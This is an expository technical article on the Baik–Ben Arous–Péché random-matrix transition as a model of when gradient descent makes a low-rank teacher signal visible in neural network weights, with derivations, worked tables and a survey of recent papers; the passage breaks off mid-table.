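# The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition as a model of how neural networks begin to learn a low-rank signal

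## Random initial weights, gradient steps and low-rank signals

The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition is a result in random matrix theory about the sum of a large matrix of random numbers and a simple, structured matrix. If the structured part is weak, the largest eigenvalue of the sum is where it would be for the random matrix alone, and its eigenvector carries almost no information about the structure. When the strength of the structured part exceeds a sharp threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and its eigenvector points partly along the structure. According to *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026), Edwards and Jones were the first to discuss the effect. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché established it in 2005.

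A neural network's weight matrices start out random, and training adds changes that are often approximately low-rank. This resembles the setting of the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché theorem, so several groups use the theorem as a model of when a network begins to learn.

### Weight matrices and singular values

A network layer takes a list $x$ of $D$ numbers and returns $N$ weighted sums of them. The weights form an $N \times D$ matrix $W$, so the layer computes $Wx$. Most networks then apply a nonlinear function to each output, but the simplest models omit this step.

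The singular values of $W$ measure how strongly it stretches different inputs. $W$ maps the sphere of unit-length inputs to an ellipsoid, and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values. Each singular value has a right singular vector, which is the input direction that $W$ stretches by that amount, and a left singular vector, which is the direction of the resulting output. The squares of the singular values are eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, so papers in this field switch freely between singular values and eigenvalues.

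The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A random matrix has full rank, meaning that all $\min(N, D)$ of its singular values are nonzero. A rank-one matrix $s\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors, has only one nonzero singular value, $s$, which is the signal strength. A layer with these weights multiplies the input's component along $v$ by $s$ and outputs the result along $u$. Input components orthogonal to $v$ do not affect the output.

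A low-rank signal is a rule in which the correct output depends on only one or a few of perhaps thousands of input directions. The standard idealisation is a target matrix $W^* = uv^\top$, so the task reduces to finding $u$ and $v$.

### Why the weights start random

Training a network with hidden layers fails if all weights start at zero. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason, which is that units that start out identical receive identical updates and never specialise. Small random initial weights avoid this by making the units differ from the start.

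How small depends on the number of inputs. Suppose a random number generator draws each entry of $W$ independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/D$. One output is $z = \sum_i W_i x_i$, a sum of $D$ random terms, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2 .$$

If each input has a typical squared size of one, the sum is about $D$ and the variance of $z$ is $\sigma^2$, whatever the width. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) gives this as one reason for dividing by the number of inputs. Without the division, the variance can shrink or grow rapidly with depth. The textbook's example uses a standard deviation of 0.05 at every width. With 16 inputs per unit, each layer passes on about $16 \times 0.05^2 = 0.04$ of the variance, so twenty layers leave a fraction of roughly $10^{-28}$. At 400 inputs, a standard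 deviation of 0.05 preserves the variance, and at 4,000 it is far too large.

The number $\sigma$ is the initial scale, and common initialisation recipes correspond to particular values of it. The textbook's version of Xavier initialisation has $\sigma^2 = 1$. Kaiming initialisation has $\sigma^2 = 2$ because the rectifier activation function sets about half of its inputs to zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) introduced Kaiming initialisation to avoid shrinking or magnifying signals exponentially with depth.

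The singular values of a large random matrix fill a continuous band, called the bulk, and $\sigma$ sets its width. With $N = 500$, $D = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, a typical initial weight has size 0.03, while a typical entry of $uv^\top$ has size 0.0014, some twenty times smaller, so nobody could find the signal by reading individual weights. But the noise has 500 singular values, none larger than about 1.7, whereas $uv^\top$ has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 1. The theory uses singular values because the signal and noise are comparable on that scale.

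### A gradient step towards a known answer

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a loss $L$ that measures the error and a step size $\eta$, one step is

$$W' = W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

Checking whether the weights have picked up the true signal requires knowing that signal, which is unknown in real data. Theorists therefore use the teacher–student model, in which a student network trains on labels produced by a teacher network with fixed weights. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) tracks how the student's overlaps with the teacher, which measure the similarity of their weights, change during training. The setup is still widely used. For example, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) trains a two-layer student on a two-layer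 teacher of the same shape, with one fresh example per step.

The simplest case has no hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, let the teacher compute $W^*x$ and the student $Wx$, with half the squared difference as the loss. For one input, the gradient is $-(W^* - W)\,xx^\top$. Averaged over endless inputs with independent coordinates of variance one, $xx^\top$ becomes the identity matrix, and the gradient is just $W - W^*$. So a step gives

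$$W' = (1-\eta)\,W + \eta\,W^* .$$

Each step shrinks the noise slightly and adds a small multiple of the teacher. If $W^* = uv^\top$, the added term is a rank-one matrix of strength $\eta$.

This model would learn from zero weights, because each output has its own target and there is no symmetry to break. It starts from random weights because deeper networks need them. The formula is also simpler than it would be for a deeper network, because the added term $\eta W^*$ is independent of the initial weights. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves a threshold theorem for rectangular matrices that relies on this independence. In a network with several layers, the gradient passes through the random weights, so the directions it adds depend on them. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) extends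 the theory to cover this dependence.

### The picture in a 2×2 matrix

Two inputs and two outputs are enough to show the effect. Let the teacher copy the first input to the first output and set the second output to zero, and let the initial draw be $W_0$:

$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The signal direction is $v = (1, 0)$, while the top right singular vector of the noise $W_0$ happens to be about $(0.17, 0.99)$, nearly perpendicular to $v$. The table below shows how the sum $W_0 + s\,uv^\top$ changes as $s$ grows. The overlap $q^2$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the sum's top right singular vector and $v$, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel.

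| Signal strength $s$ | Top singular value | Overlap $q^2$ | Single gradient step with the same overlap, $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.21 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

While $s$ is small, the top singular value barely changes and its singular vector stays close to the one set by the noise. Somewhere between $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the vector turns toward the signal, and from then on the top singular value grows roughly linearly with $s$.

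The last column connects this to training. A gradient step multiplies $W_0$ by $1-\eta$ and adds $\eta\,uv^\top$. Rescaling a matrix does not change its singular vectors, so a step of size $\eta$ gives the same singular vectors as adding a signal of strength $\eta/(1-\eta)$ to $W_0$. Small steps accumulate, so seven steps of size 0.1 leave 48% of the noise and add 52% of the teacher, which is almost the same mixture as one step of size 0.5.

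In a matrix this small the change is gradual, and another draw of $W_0$ could have pointed closer to $v$ from the start. In a large matrix, with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to $v$. The overlap then stays near zero until $s$ reaches a definite value, the BBP threshold, which depends on $\sigma$ and on the shape ratio $r = N/D$.

### Does learning wait for the threshold?

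At least for simple models, random matrix theory gives the exact strength the accumulated update must reach before the signal appears in the weights. Whether learning depends on reaching that strength is harder to answer, and researchers do not all describe it in the same way.

Coeurdoux and colleagues write that in their framework learning occurs when an isolated eigenvalue separates from the bulk. Park, Bocchi and colleagues make the milder claim that optimisation is slower while the noise hides the signal. Their own linear model gives little support even to that. Subtracting $W^*$ from both sides of the update rule gives $W' - W^* = (1-\eta)(W - W^*)$. The average loss is half the sum of the squared entries of $W - W^*$, so every step multiplies it by $(1-\eta)^2$, regardless of where the top singular vector points. With $\eta = 0.1$ in the 2×2 example, the loss starts at 0.775 and falls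 by 19% per step. The overlap passes one half at the sixth step, but the loss keeps falling at the same rate. The threshold depends on $\sigma$ but the factor $(1-\eta)^2$ does not, so a student with larger initial weights takes longer to show the signal while its loss shrinks by the same proportion at every step. Park, Bocchi and colleagues note that the model converges to the teacher for any step size below one.

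Part of the disagreement is over what "learning" means. If it means that someone could read off the direction $v$ from the weights alone, then learning starts at the threshold more or less by definition. If it means that the error falls, the linear model shows that learning need not start there. In networks with several layers, the update to one layer depends on what the others already compute, so an aligned direction in the first layer could speed up everything after it. Experiments would have to show whether it does.

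### Three matrices, one theorem

Papers on this subject apply the BBP theorem to the weights, the gradient (or a record of successive updates), or the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. All three can have a bulk of eigenvalues or singular values, with single outliers outside it. A result about one may not hold for another, even in the linear model.

In this model, the top direction of the weights turns from noise to signal during training. The gradient is $W - W^*$, and each step only multiplies it by $1-\eta$, so its singular vectors never change. In the 2×2 example, the gradient's top right singular vector has an overlap of 0.18 with $v$ at the first step and still 0.18 at the hundredth, when the weights match the teacher almost perfectly. The Hessian is the identity matrix throughout training for any teacher, so it doesn't show the transition.

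With limited data and a nonlinear student, the Hessian becomes informative when the number of examples per input dimension, $\alpha$, is large enough. This threshold does not involve any gradient updates. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) studies the Hessian at random weights, before any training. For one such problem, *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) puts the critical $\alpha$ at 1.13. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also proves a sharp transition in Hessian outliers, for directions that are hard to learn. Such an outlier means that the curvature at the starting point contains some information about the signal, even though the weights are still pure noise.

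*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) stacks about ten successive updates of a whole language model as the rows of one matrix with around $10^8$ columns. Xu puts the BBP threshold at 0.2 to 1.5 and the smallest observed singular value at 12 to 80. From this, Xu concludes that every direction is signal and the threshold is "vacuous", and analyzes the gaps between strong and weak signals instead.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the threshold applies to the signal's strength before noise is added, while an observed singular value includes the noise. Ten rows of pure noise with $1.6 \times 10^8$ entries each are nearly at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length, so all ten singular values are close to that length, which is about 65 times Xu's threshold. A matrix with no signal would pass the same test, so Xu's conclusion depends on a separate estimate of the noise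 level. The conclusion also has little bearing on single weight matrices, which are far closer to square. Xu adds that the threshold could matter again in an analysis of one layer at a time.

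## When a low-rank signal becomes visible in a random matrix

Let $X$ be an $N \times D$ matrix of pure noise with entries of variance $\sigma^2/D$, like the initial weights above, and add a rank-one signal of strength $s$:

$$W = X + s\,uv^\top .$$

If $N$ and $D$ are large, the top singular value of $W$ and the overlaps of its singular vectors with $u$ and $v$ are almost the same for every draw of the noise. Exact formulas give these quantities in terms of $s$, $\sigma$ and $r = N/D$. During training, $s$ and $\sigma$ both change, so the signal crosses the threshold at a particular moment, but the formulas are easier to follow for a fixed noise level.

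### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Without a signal, the squared singular values of $X$ fill a band whose shape Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967. For $N \le D$ their density is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - x)(x - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi r\sigma^2 x}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt r)^2,$$

and it is zero outside the interval from $\lambda_-$ to $\lambda_+$. The singular values themselves therefore run from $\sigma(1-\sqrt r)$ to $\sigma(1+\sqrt r)$. With $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the example for the rest of this section, the bulk covers 0.293 to 1.707.

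The band of singular values widens as the rows overlap more. When there are far fewer rows than columns, as in Xu's stack of ten updates, every singular value is close to the length of a row, about $\sigma$ here. The overlap grows with $r$, and at $r = 1$ the singular values range from 0 to $2\sigma$.

Near the upper edge, the density falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. Without this decay, there would be no threshold.

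### The outlier and the two overlaps

For Gaussian noise, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that an outlier appears when

$$s > \sigma r^{1/4}.$$

Its position $z$ then satisfies

$$z^2 = \frac{(s^2+\sigma^2)(s^2+r\sigma^2)}{s^2}.$$

Below the threshold, the top singular value stays at the bulk edge, $\sigma(1+\sqrt r)$. Above it, the squared cosine between the top left singular vector and $u$ is

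$$q^2 = 1 - \frac{r\sigma^2(\sigma^2+s^2)}{s^2(s^2+r\sigma^2)} = \frac{s^4 - r\sigma^4}{s^2(s^2+r\sigma^2)}.$$

The right singular vector has its own overlap with $v$, which is the one in the 2×2 example earlier:

$$q_v^2 = \frac{s^4 - r\sigma^4}{s^2(s^2+\sigma^2)}.$$

Both overlaps have the same numerator, so both reach zero at the threshold, and both are zero below it.

| Signal strength $s$ | Top singular value | Left overlap $q^2$ | Right overlap $q_v^2$ |
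|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.707 (bulk edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.841 (threshold) | 1.707 (bulk edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.732 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.993 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.372 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.249 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A signal of strength 1 produces an outlier even though many of the noise's singular values are larger, because $W$ stretches the direction $v$ by the signal and the noise together.

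For the same reason, the outlier singular value $z$ is larger than the true signal strength $s$. At $s = 1.5$, it is 1.99. Since $z^2 = s^2 + \sigma^2(1+r) + r\sigma^4/s^2$, anyone who knows $\sigma$ can solve for $s$ from the observed $z$.

The overlap is also a more sensitive indicator than the outlier's position. A little algebra gives

$$z^2 - \lambda_+ = \left(s - \frac{\sigma^2\sqrt r}{s}\right)^2,$$

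so the gap between outlier and bulk grows as the square of the distance past the threshold, while the overlap grows in proportion to that distance. At $s = 1$ the left overlap is already a third, although the outlier has moved by only 0.025.

### Deriving the threshold

The derivation reduces a problem about $N + D$ dimensions to a 2×2 determinant.

Singular values are awkward to handle directly, so begin with the symmetric matrix

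$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & X \\ X^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose nonzero eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of $X$. Adding the signal to $X$ adds $UKU^\top$ to $H$, where

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} u & 0 \\ 0 & v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & s \\ s & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A number $z$ is a singular value of $W$ when $\det(z - H - UKU^\top) = 0$. The determinant identity for low-rank changes splits this into two factors:

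$$\det(z - H - UKU^\top) = \det(z-H)\,\det\!\big(I_2 - K\,U^\top (z-H)^{-1} U\big).$$

Above the bulk the factor $\det(z-H)$ is never zero, because $X$ has no singular values there. Any outlier must therefore make the 2×2 determinant zero. The matrix $(z-H)^{-1}$ is the resolvent of $H$, and only three numbers from it matter:

$$a = u^\top \frac{z}{z^2 - XX^\top}u, \qquad d = v^\top \frac{z}{z^2 - X^\top X}v, \qquad b = u^\top \frac{1}{z^2 - XX^\top}Xv .$$

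In terms of these, the condition for an outlier is $(1 - sb)^2 = s^2 ad$.

The next step uses the independence of signal and noise. Since $u$ has no special relation to $X$, it has a squared component of about $1/N$ along each eigenvector of $XX^\top$. So $a$ is close to an average over the whole spectrum. Write $x = z^2$ and

$$g(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1}{x - \lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the squared singular values of $X$. Then $a \approx z\,g$. The matrix $X^\top X$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues and $D - N$ additional zeros, which gives $d \approx r z\,g + (1-r)/z$. The term $b$ connects two unrelated directions and shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. What remains is

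$$g\,(r x g + 1 - r) = \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

To use this, one needs $g$ for pure noise. Let $y_j$ be the columns of $X$, so that $XX^\top = \sum_j y_j y_j^\top$, and let $G = (x - XX^\top)^{-1}$. Taking the trace of $xG - I = XX^\top G$ gives $N(xg - 1) = \sum_j y_j^\top G y_j$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how an inverse changes after a rank-one update, turns each term on the right into $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the same expression with column $j$ left out of $G$. Since $y_j$ is independent of the other columns, $t \approx r\sigma^2 g$. There are $D$ such terms, so

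$$x = \frac1g + \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - r\sigma^2 g}.$$

This equation contains the Marchenko–Pastur law. Substituting it into the outlier condition cancels nearly everything and leaves

$$g = \frac{1}{s^2 + r\sigma^2}.$$

Substituting this value of $g$ into the equation for $x$ gives the outlier formula above. Park and colleagues derive the same formula using $WW^\top$ instead. In their version, $s^2 + r\sigma^2$ is the squared length of $Wv = su + Xv$, with the signal contributing $s^2$ and the noise $r\sigma^2$.

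The threshold follows from asking when a solution exists. Above the bulk, $g$ falls steadily from its value $g_+$ at the edge towards zero, so the equation has a solution only if $1/(s^2 + r\sigma^2) < g_+$. At the edge, $x$ as a function of $g$ reaches a minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{g_+^2} = \frac{r\sigma^4}{(1 - r\sigma^2 g_+)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_+ = \frac{1}{\sigma^2(r + \sqrt r)}.$$

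The condition becomes $s^2 + r\sigma^2 > \sigma^2(r + \sqrt r)$, or $s > \sigma r^{1/4}$.

The density of singular values falls to zero as a square root at the edge of the bulk, so few singular values lie close to the edge and $g_+$ is finite. A weak signal produces no outlier because that would require a larger $g$ than the noise gives anywhere outside the bulk. If the density did not fall to zero, $g$ would be infinite at the edge and every signal, however weak, would produce an outlier.

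The overlaps take two more lines. Raising $s$ slightly raises $z$ at a rate equal to the product of the two cosines, so

$$q\,q_v = \frac{dz}{ds} = \frac{s^4 - r\sigma^4}{s^3 z}.$$

The eigenvector equation for the enlarged matrix gives $q = s\,a\,q_v$, so $q^2/q_v^2 = (s^2+\sigma^2)/(s^2+r\sigma^2)$. This ratio and the product of the overlaps together determine both overlaps. When $r < 1$, the left overlap is larger because there are fewer output dimensions than input dimensions, so noise can perturb the left vector in fewer directions than the right.

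### How the result came about

In 1976, Sam Edwards and R. C. Jones studied a symmetric version in which every entry of the random matrix has the same small nonzero average. This amounts to adding a rank-one signal of strength $s$ along the all-ones vector. For noise of scale $\sigma$, the bulk of the eigenvalues runs from $-2\sigma$ to $2\sigma$. They found that an isolated eigenvalue appears at $s + \sigma^2/s$ once $s$ exceeds $\sigma$ (as summarised in *Signal reconstruction in rough landscapes*, Cammarota, 2022).

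Physicists later met the same phenomenon as a limit on learning. In 1994 Timothy Watkin and Jean-Pierre Nadal analysed how well any method can find a hidden direction in unlabelled examples. *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning* uses the name "retarded learning" for cases where the direction is impossible to learn below a critical number of examples per dimension. The matrix formula gives a threshold of this kind for one method, taking the top singular vector of the data. If the columns of $W$ are $D$ examples of $N$ variables and the signal raises the variance along one direction by a factor of $1 + s^2/\sigma^2$, the condition $s > \sigma r^{1/4}$ becomes $D/N > (\sigma^2/s^2)^2$. For a direction with 50% more variance than the rest, this method needs more than four examples per variable.

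Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2004, published in the *Annals of Probability* in 2005 and usually cited by that date), studied complex Gaussian data whose true covariance has all eigenvalues equal to one except for a fixed number. They computed the full probability distribution of the largest sample eigenvalue, where earlier work had mostly given its typical position. In the notation used here, the critical value of the true eigenvalue is $1 + \sqrt r$. They wrote that this number came out of the details of the calculation and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. They could only conjecture the same threshold for real data.

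Péché extended their theorem on eigenvalues to Hermitian matrices in *The largest eigenvalue of small rank perturbations of Hermitian random matrices*. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi then covered eigenvectors as well in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009), and later treated rectangular matrices, which are the ones that matter for network layers. Their rectangular theorem applies to real and complex matrices and allows non-Gaussian noise. It replaces the Marchenko–Pastur law with the singular value distribution of the noise, and the derivation above still works with a different function $g$.

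### Why the transition is gradual in a real layer

These formulas describe infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix of pure noise, the top singular value varies from draw to draw. Its square, the top eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, fluctuates by an amount proportional to $D^{-2/3}$ and follows the Tracy–Widom law, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest eigenvalue of many kinds of random matrix. An outlier that has separated from the bulk fluctuates more, by an amount proportional to $D^{-1/2}$, and with a single signal its distribution is Gaussian.

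Between these two regimes is a critical window in which neither description holds. Baik and colleagues found that the law of the top eigenvalue changes continuously from one to the other as the signal crosses this window. Converted to the present notation, a window one unit wide on each side of the threshold is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} = \sqrt r \;\pm\; \sqrt r\,(1+\sqrt r)^{2/3}\,N^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of one third makes the window narrow slowly. A matrix with 1,000 times as many rows and columns has a window only ten times narrower. For $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$:

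| Matrix size | Standard deviation of the top noise singular value | Critical window for $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 200 | 0.025 | 0.70 to 0.96 |
| 500 × 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| 4,000 × 8,000 | 0.002 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

In a layer with a few hundred rows, the overlap climbs from chance level to something clearly larger over a range of signal strengths about 20% wide, with no sharp threshold at 0.841. Deciding whether a given outlier is real is harder still, because the gap between it and the bulk opens slowly. At $s = 1$ the predicted outlier is 0.025 above the edge, which in a 100 × 200 matrix is one standard deviation of the largest singular value of the noise.

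Park and colleagues measured this rounding in their linear teacher–student model, at $r = 0.5$ with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 rows. The overlap scattered less as the matrix grew, and its average approached the infinite-size curve. They also located the threshold from these modest sizes with a Binder cumulant, a ratio of moments of the overlap. When the cumulant is plotted against the step size, the curves for different matrix sizes cross at one point, which agreed with the predicted threshold. Random matrix theory can therefore correctly predict the location of the transition even where no single matrix shows a sharp one.

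At very small sizes the threshold is only a rough guide. *Compact and Infinite-Order Error Analysis for Null-Space SVD Estimation* (2026) studies a 6 × 100 matrix with signal strength 1.04, for which the theorem puts the critical noise level at $\sigma \approx 2.10$. It reports that results at intermediate noise levels are consistent with a mixture of signal and noise, and it does not claim that its finite-size measurements converge to the BBP threshold. Extrapolating the window formula to six rows gives a range from about 1.6 to 3.5, so a blurred result is expected.

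### What has to be true of the noise

The derivation assumed that the signal was independent of the noise when it replaced $a$ and $d$ with averages. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi make this assumption precise by drawing $u$ and $v$ at random, separately from $X$. For Gaussian noise, any fixed $u$ and $v$ also work, because the noise has no preferred directions. The threshold can disappear if the signal is correlated with the noise. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are the top singular vectors of $X$, adding $s\,uv^\top$ moves the top singular value from 1.707 to $1.707 + s$, so every positive $s$ produces an outlier. A signal that depends on the weights, as the gradient in a deep network does, may therefore have a different threshold.

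The threshold also depends on the shape of the noise spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi consider a random square orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal one. The bulk is a single point, so the density does not thin out towards an edge, and a signal of any strength $s$ produces an outlier at $z = (s + \sqrt{s^2+4})/2$. Their overlap formula gives $z^2/(z^2+1)$ here, which is never below one half. An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so even a tiny signal determines the top singular direction, which then lies about halfway between $v$ and the input that the noise maps to $u$. Some practitioners initialise networks with orthogonal matrices, and the rule $s > \sigma r^{1/4}$ does not apply to those layers at the start of training.

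Another assumption is that the largest singular value of the noise lies at the edge of the bulk, which heavy-tailed noise violates. A matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as its largest entry. In a 500 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix with $\sigma = 1$, the largest entry is only about 0.15, far below the edge. But if the probability of an entry larger than $t$ standard deviations falls off like $t^{-\mu}$, the largest of the $ND$ entries is of order $(ND)^{1/\mu}\sigma/\sqrt D$, which grows like $D^{2/\mu - 1/2}$ when $N/D$ is fixed. For $\mu < 4$ this increases without limit, and the matrix acquires outliers caused by its largest entries rather than by any signal. Standard initialisation avoids this problem because it uses Gaussian or uniform numbers. Trained weights may have heavy tails, so an outlier found after training is weaker evidence of a low-rank signal.

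*BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) studies a symmetric matrix whose noise variance differs at random from entry to entry. In most of the cases it covers, more variation in the variance raises the threshold. But the threshold can drop when many entries have almost no noise, because those entries show the signal nearly uncorrupted.

### Sparse noise

If most noise entries are exactly zero, the appearance of an outlier and the alignment of the top vector may no longer coincide. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025), in *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, analysed symmetric noise matrices in which each row has only a handful of nonzero entries, however large the matrix. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked the results by diagonalising large matrices.

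Their cleanest case has exactly $c$ ones in every row and zeros elsewhere. The noise then has an outlier of its own. The all-ones vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $c$, while the bulk ends at $2\sqrt{c-1}$. With a signal whose entries average to zero, the two events occur at

$$s_{\text{bulk}} = \frac{c-2}{\sqrt{c-1}}, \qquad s_{\text{top}} = \frac{c(c-2)}{c-1}.$$

The signal's eigenvalue leaves the bulk at $s_{\text{bulk}}$ and overtakes the noise's outlier at $s_{\text{top}}$. For $c = 4$ these thresholds are 1.15 and 2.67. At $s = 2$, the top eigenvector has no overlap with the signal, while the second eigenvector has an overlap of 0.41. When $s$ passes 2.67, the two eigenvalues swap order, and the top eigenvector's overlap jumps from zero to 0.6.

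This result shows that looking only at the top singular vector can miss a signal that is visible in the second. We learn less from it about sparsity itself, because the noise's outlier comes from its nonzero mean. A dense matrix with a large enough nonzero mean would also have an outlier, and Edwards and Jones had in effect studied that case, with the mean as the signal. Ordinary initial weights have mean zero, so they don't have this outlier. Sparse matrices with low-rank additions occur in methods for compressing and fine-tuning language models. Adomaityte and colleagues offer their model as a first step towards a theory of these methods, but caution that real weights have much more structure.

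It is less clear how sparse the noise can be before the approach fails. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) proves a BBP transition for noise above a certain density. It also suggests that no such result is possible when the fraction of nonzero entries in an $n \times n$ matrix falls below roughly $\log n / n$, about seven entries per row at $n = 1{,}000$, because nobody could distinguish outliers caused by the noise from those caused by the signal. The formulas for $c = 4$ don't contradict this, because Adomaityte and colleagues limit how many nonzero entries a row can have. If entries are placed at random without this limit, the fullest row gets fuller as the matrix grows, and it creates an outlier that also grows.

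### When the number of signals grows with the matrix

The theorem also assumes that the number of signal directions stays fixed as $N$ and $D$ go to infinity. If there are a few directions of different strengths, each crosses the threshold separately and the formulas apply to each. A task with hundreds of relevant directions in a layer of a few thousand rows does not fit this assumption well.

Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, study a signal with $K$ directions of equal strength $s$, where $K$ is a fixed fraction of $N$. The signal's singular values no longer sit at one point. Noise spreads them into a second band, and the signal also reshapes the noise bulk. In place of a lone outlier leaving the bulk, the transition is now the moment when one continuous band splits into two. For small $K/N$ the critical strength, in the notation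 used here, is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} \approx \sqrt r\left[1 + \tfrac32 (1+\sqrt r)^{2/3}\left(\frac KN\right)^{1/3}\right].$$

The threshold increases roughly with the cube root of the number of signal directions per row, so even a small fraction raises it noticeably. At $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, one signal direction per thousand rows raises the threshold from 0.841 to about 0.93, and one per hundred raises it to roughly 1.0. The threshold rises because the entire signal band has to separate from the bulk, and noise widens both.

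The correction has the same form as the critical window of Baik and colleagues, and setting $K = 1$ gives $3/2$ times the half-width of that window. The formula describes a limit in which $K$ grows, so the match proves nothing about a single signal, but it suggests that finite-size rounding and the crowding of many signals are closely related. Both depend on how few singular values the noise has near its edge.

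The threshold of Forner and colleagues concerns a gap in the spectrum and does not directly measure alignment, since two merged bands can still contain directions that point partly along the signal. This distinction matters more when the signal strengths vary. For a full-rank signal whose squared singular values follow a power law between 0.1 and 10, Forner and colleagues find that the upper part of the noisy spectrum keeps the same power law. Counting isolated outliers in such a matrix would badly underestimate how much of it is signal.

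## Gradient descent on a linear network: when the signal appears

The noise and the signal both change during training, so the time at which the teacher becomes visible in the student's weights depends on both. Park, Bocchi and colleagues calculated this time exactly for their one-layer linear model, in which each step replaces $W$ with $(1-\eta)W + \eta W^*$. The teacher is $W^* = uv^\top$, with strength 1, and the student starts from random weights $W(0)$ of scale $\sigma$.

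### The weights after t steps

Each step multiplies the difference between student and teacher by $1-\eta$, so $t$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta)^t$. Solving for the weights gives

$$W(t) = (1-\eta)^t\,W(0) + \big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big]\,W^* .$$

For step sizes below one, the student moves along the straight line from its starting point to the teacher.

The first term is a random matrix of scale $(1-\eta)^t\sigma$. The second is a rank-one signal of strength $1-(1-\eta)^t$, independent of the noise. The threshold theorem therefore applies at every step, and an outlier appears when

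$$1-(1-\eta)^t > (1-\eta)^t\,\sigma r^{1/4}.$$

Dividing by $(1-\eta)^t$ turns this into

$$(1-\eta)^{-t} - 1 > \sigma r^{1/4}.$$

The left side is the equivalent strength of $t$ steps, meaning the signal strength that gives the same singular vectors when added to the unshrunk $W(0)$. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1 it grows without limit, so the teacher always becomes visible in the end, however large the initial weights. The critical time is

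$$t_c = -\frac{\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma)}{\ln(1-\eta)} .$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the logarithm in the numerator is 0.610. A step size of 0.1 gives $t_c = 5.8$ steps, and a step size of 0.01 gives 60.7. For small steps, $\ln(1-\eta)$ is close to $-\eta$, so $\eta t_c$ stays close to 0.61. The initial scale has a weaker effect because $t_c$ depends on it only logarithmically. Making the initial weights ten times larger delays the outlier from step 5.8 to step 21.3 at $\eta = 0.1$.

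Coeurdoux and colleagues derive the same condition by treating training as a continuous flow, the limit of very small steps. Time is $\tau = \eta t$, and the signal grows as $1-e^{-\tau}$. Their initial matrix is square and symmetric with $\sigma = 1$. If all input directions have equal variance and the labels contain no noise, their outlier equation for a teacher of strength $s^*$ reduces to $s^*(1-e^{-\tau}) > e^{-\tau}$. This is the inequality above with $r = 1$ and a general teacher strength.

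The table below follows one run with $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, using the large-matrix formulas. The last column is the average loss for $N = 100$.

| Step | Signal strength | Edge of the bulk | Top singular value | Left overlap $q^2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 | 26.8 |
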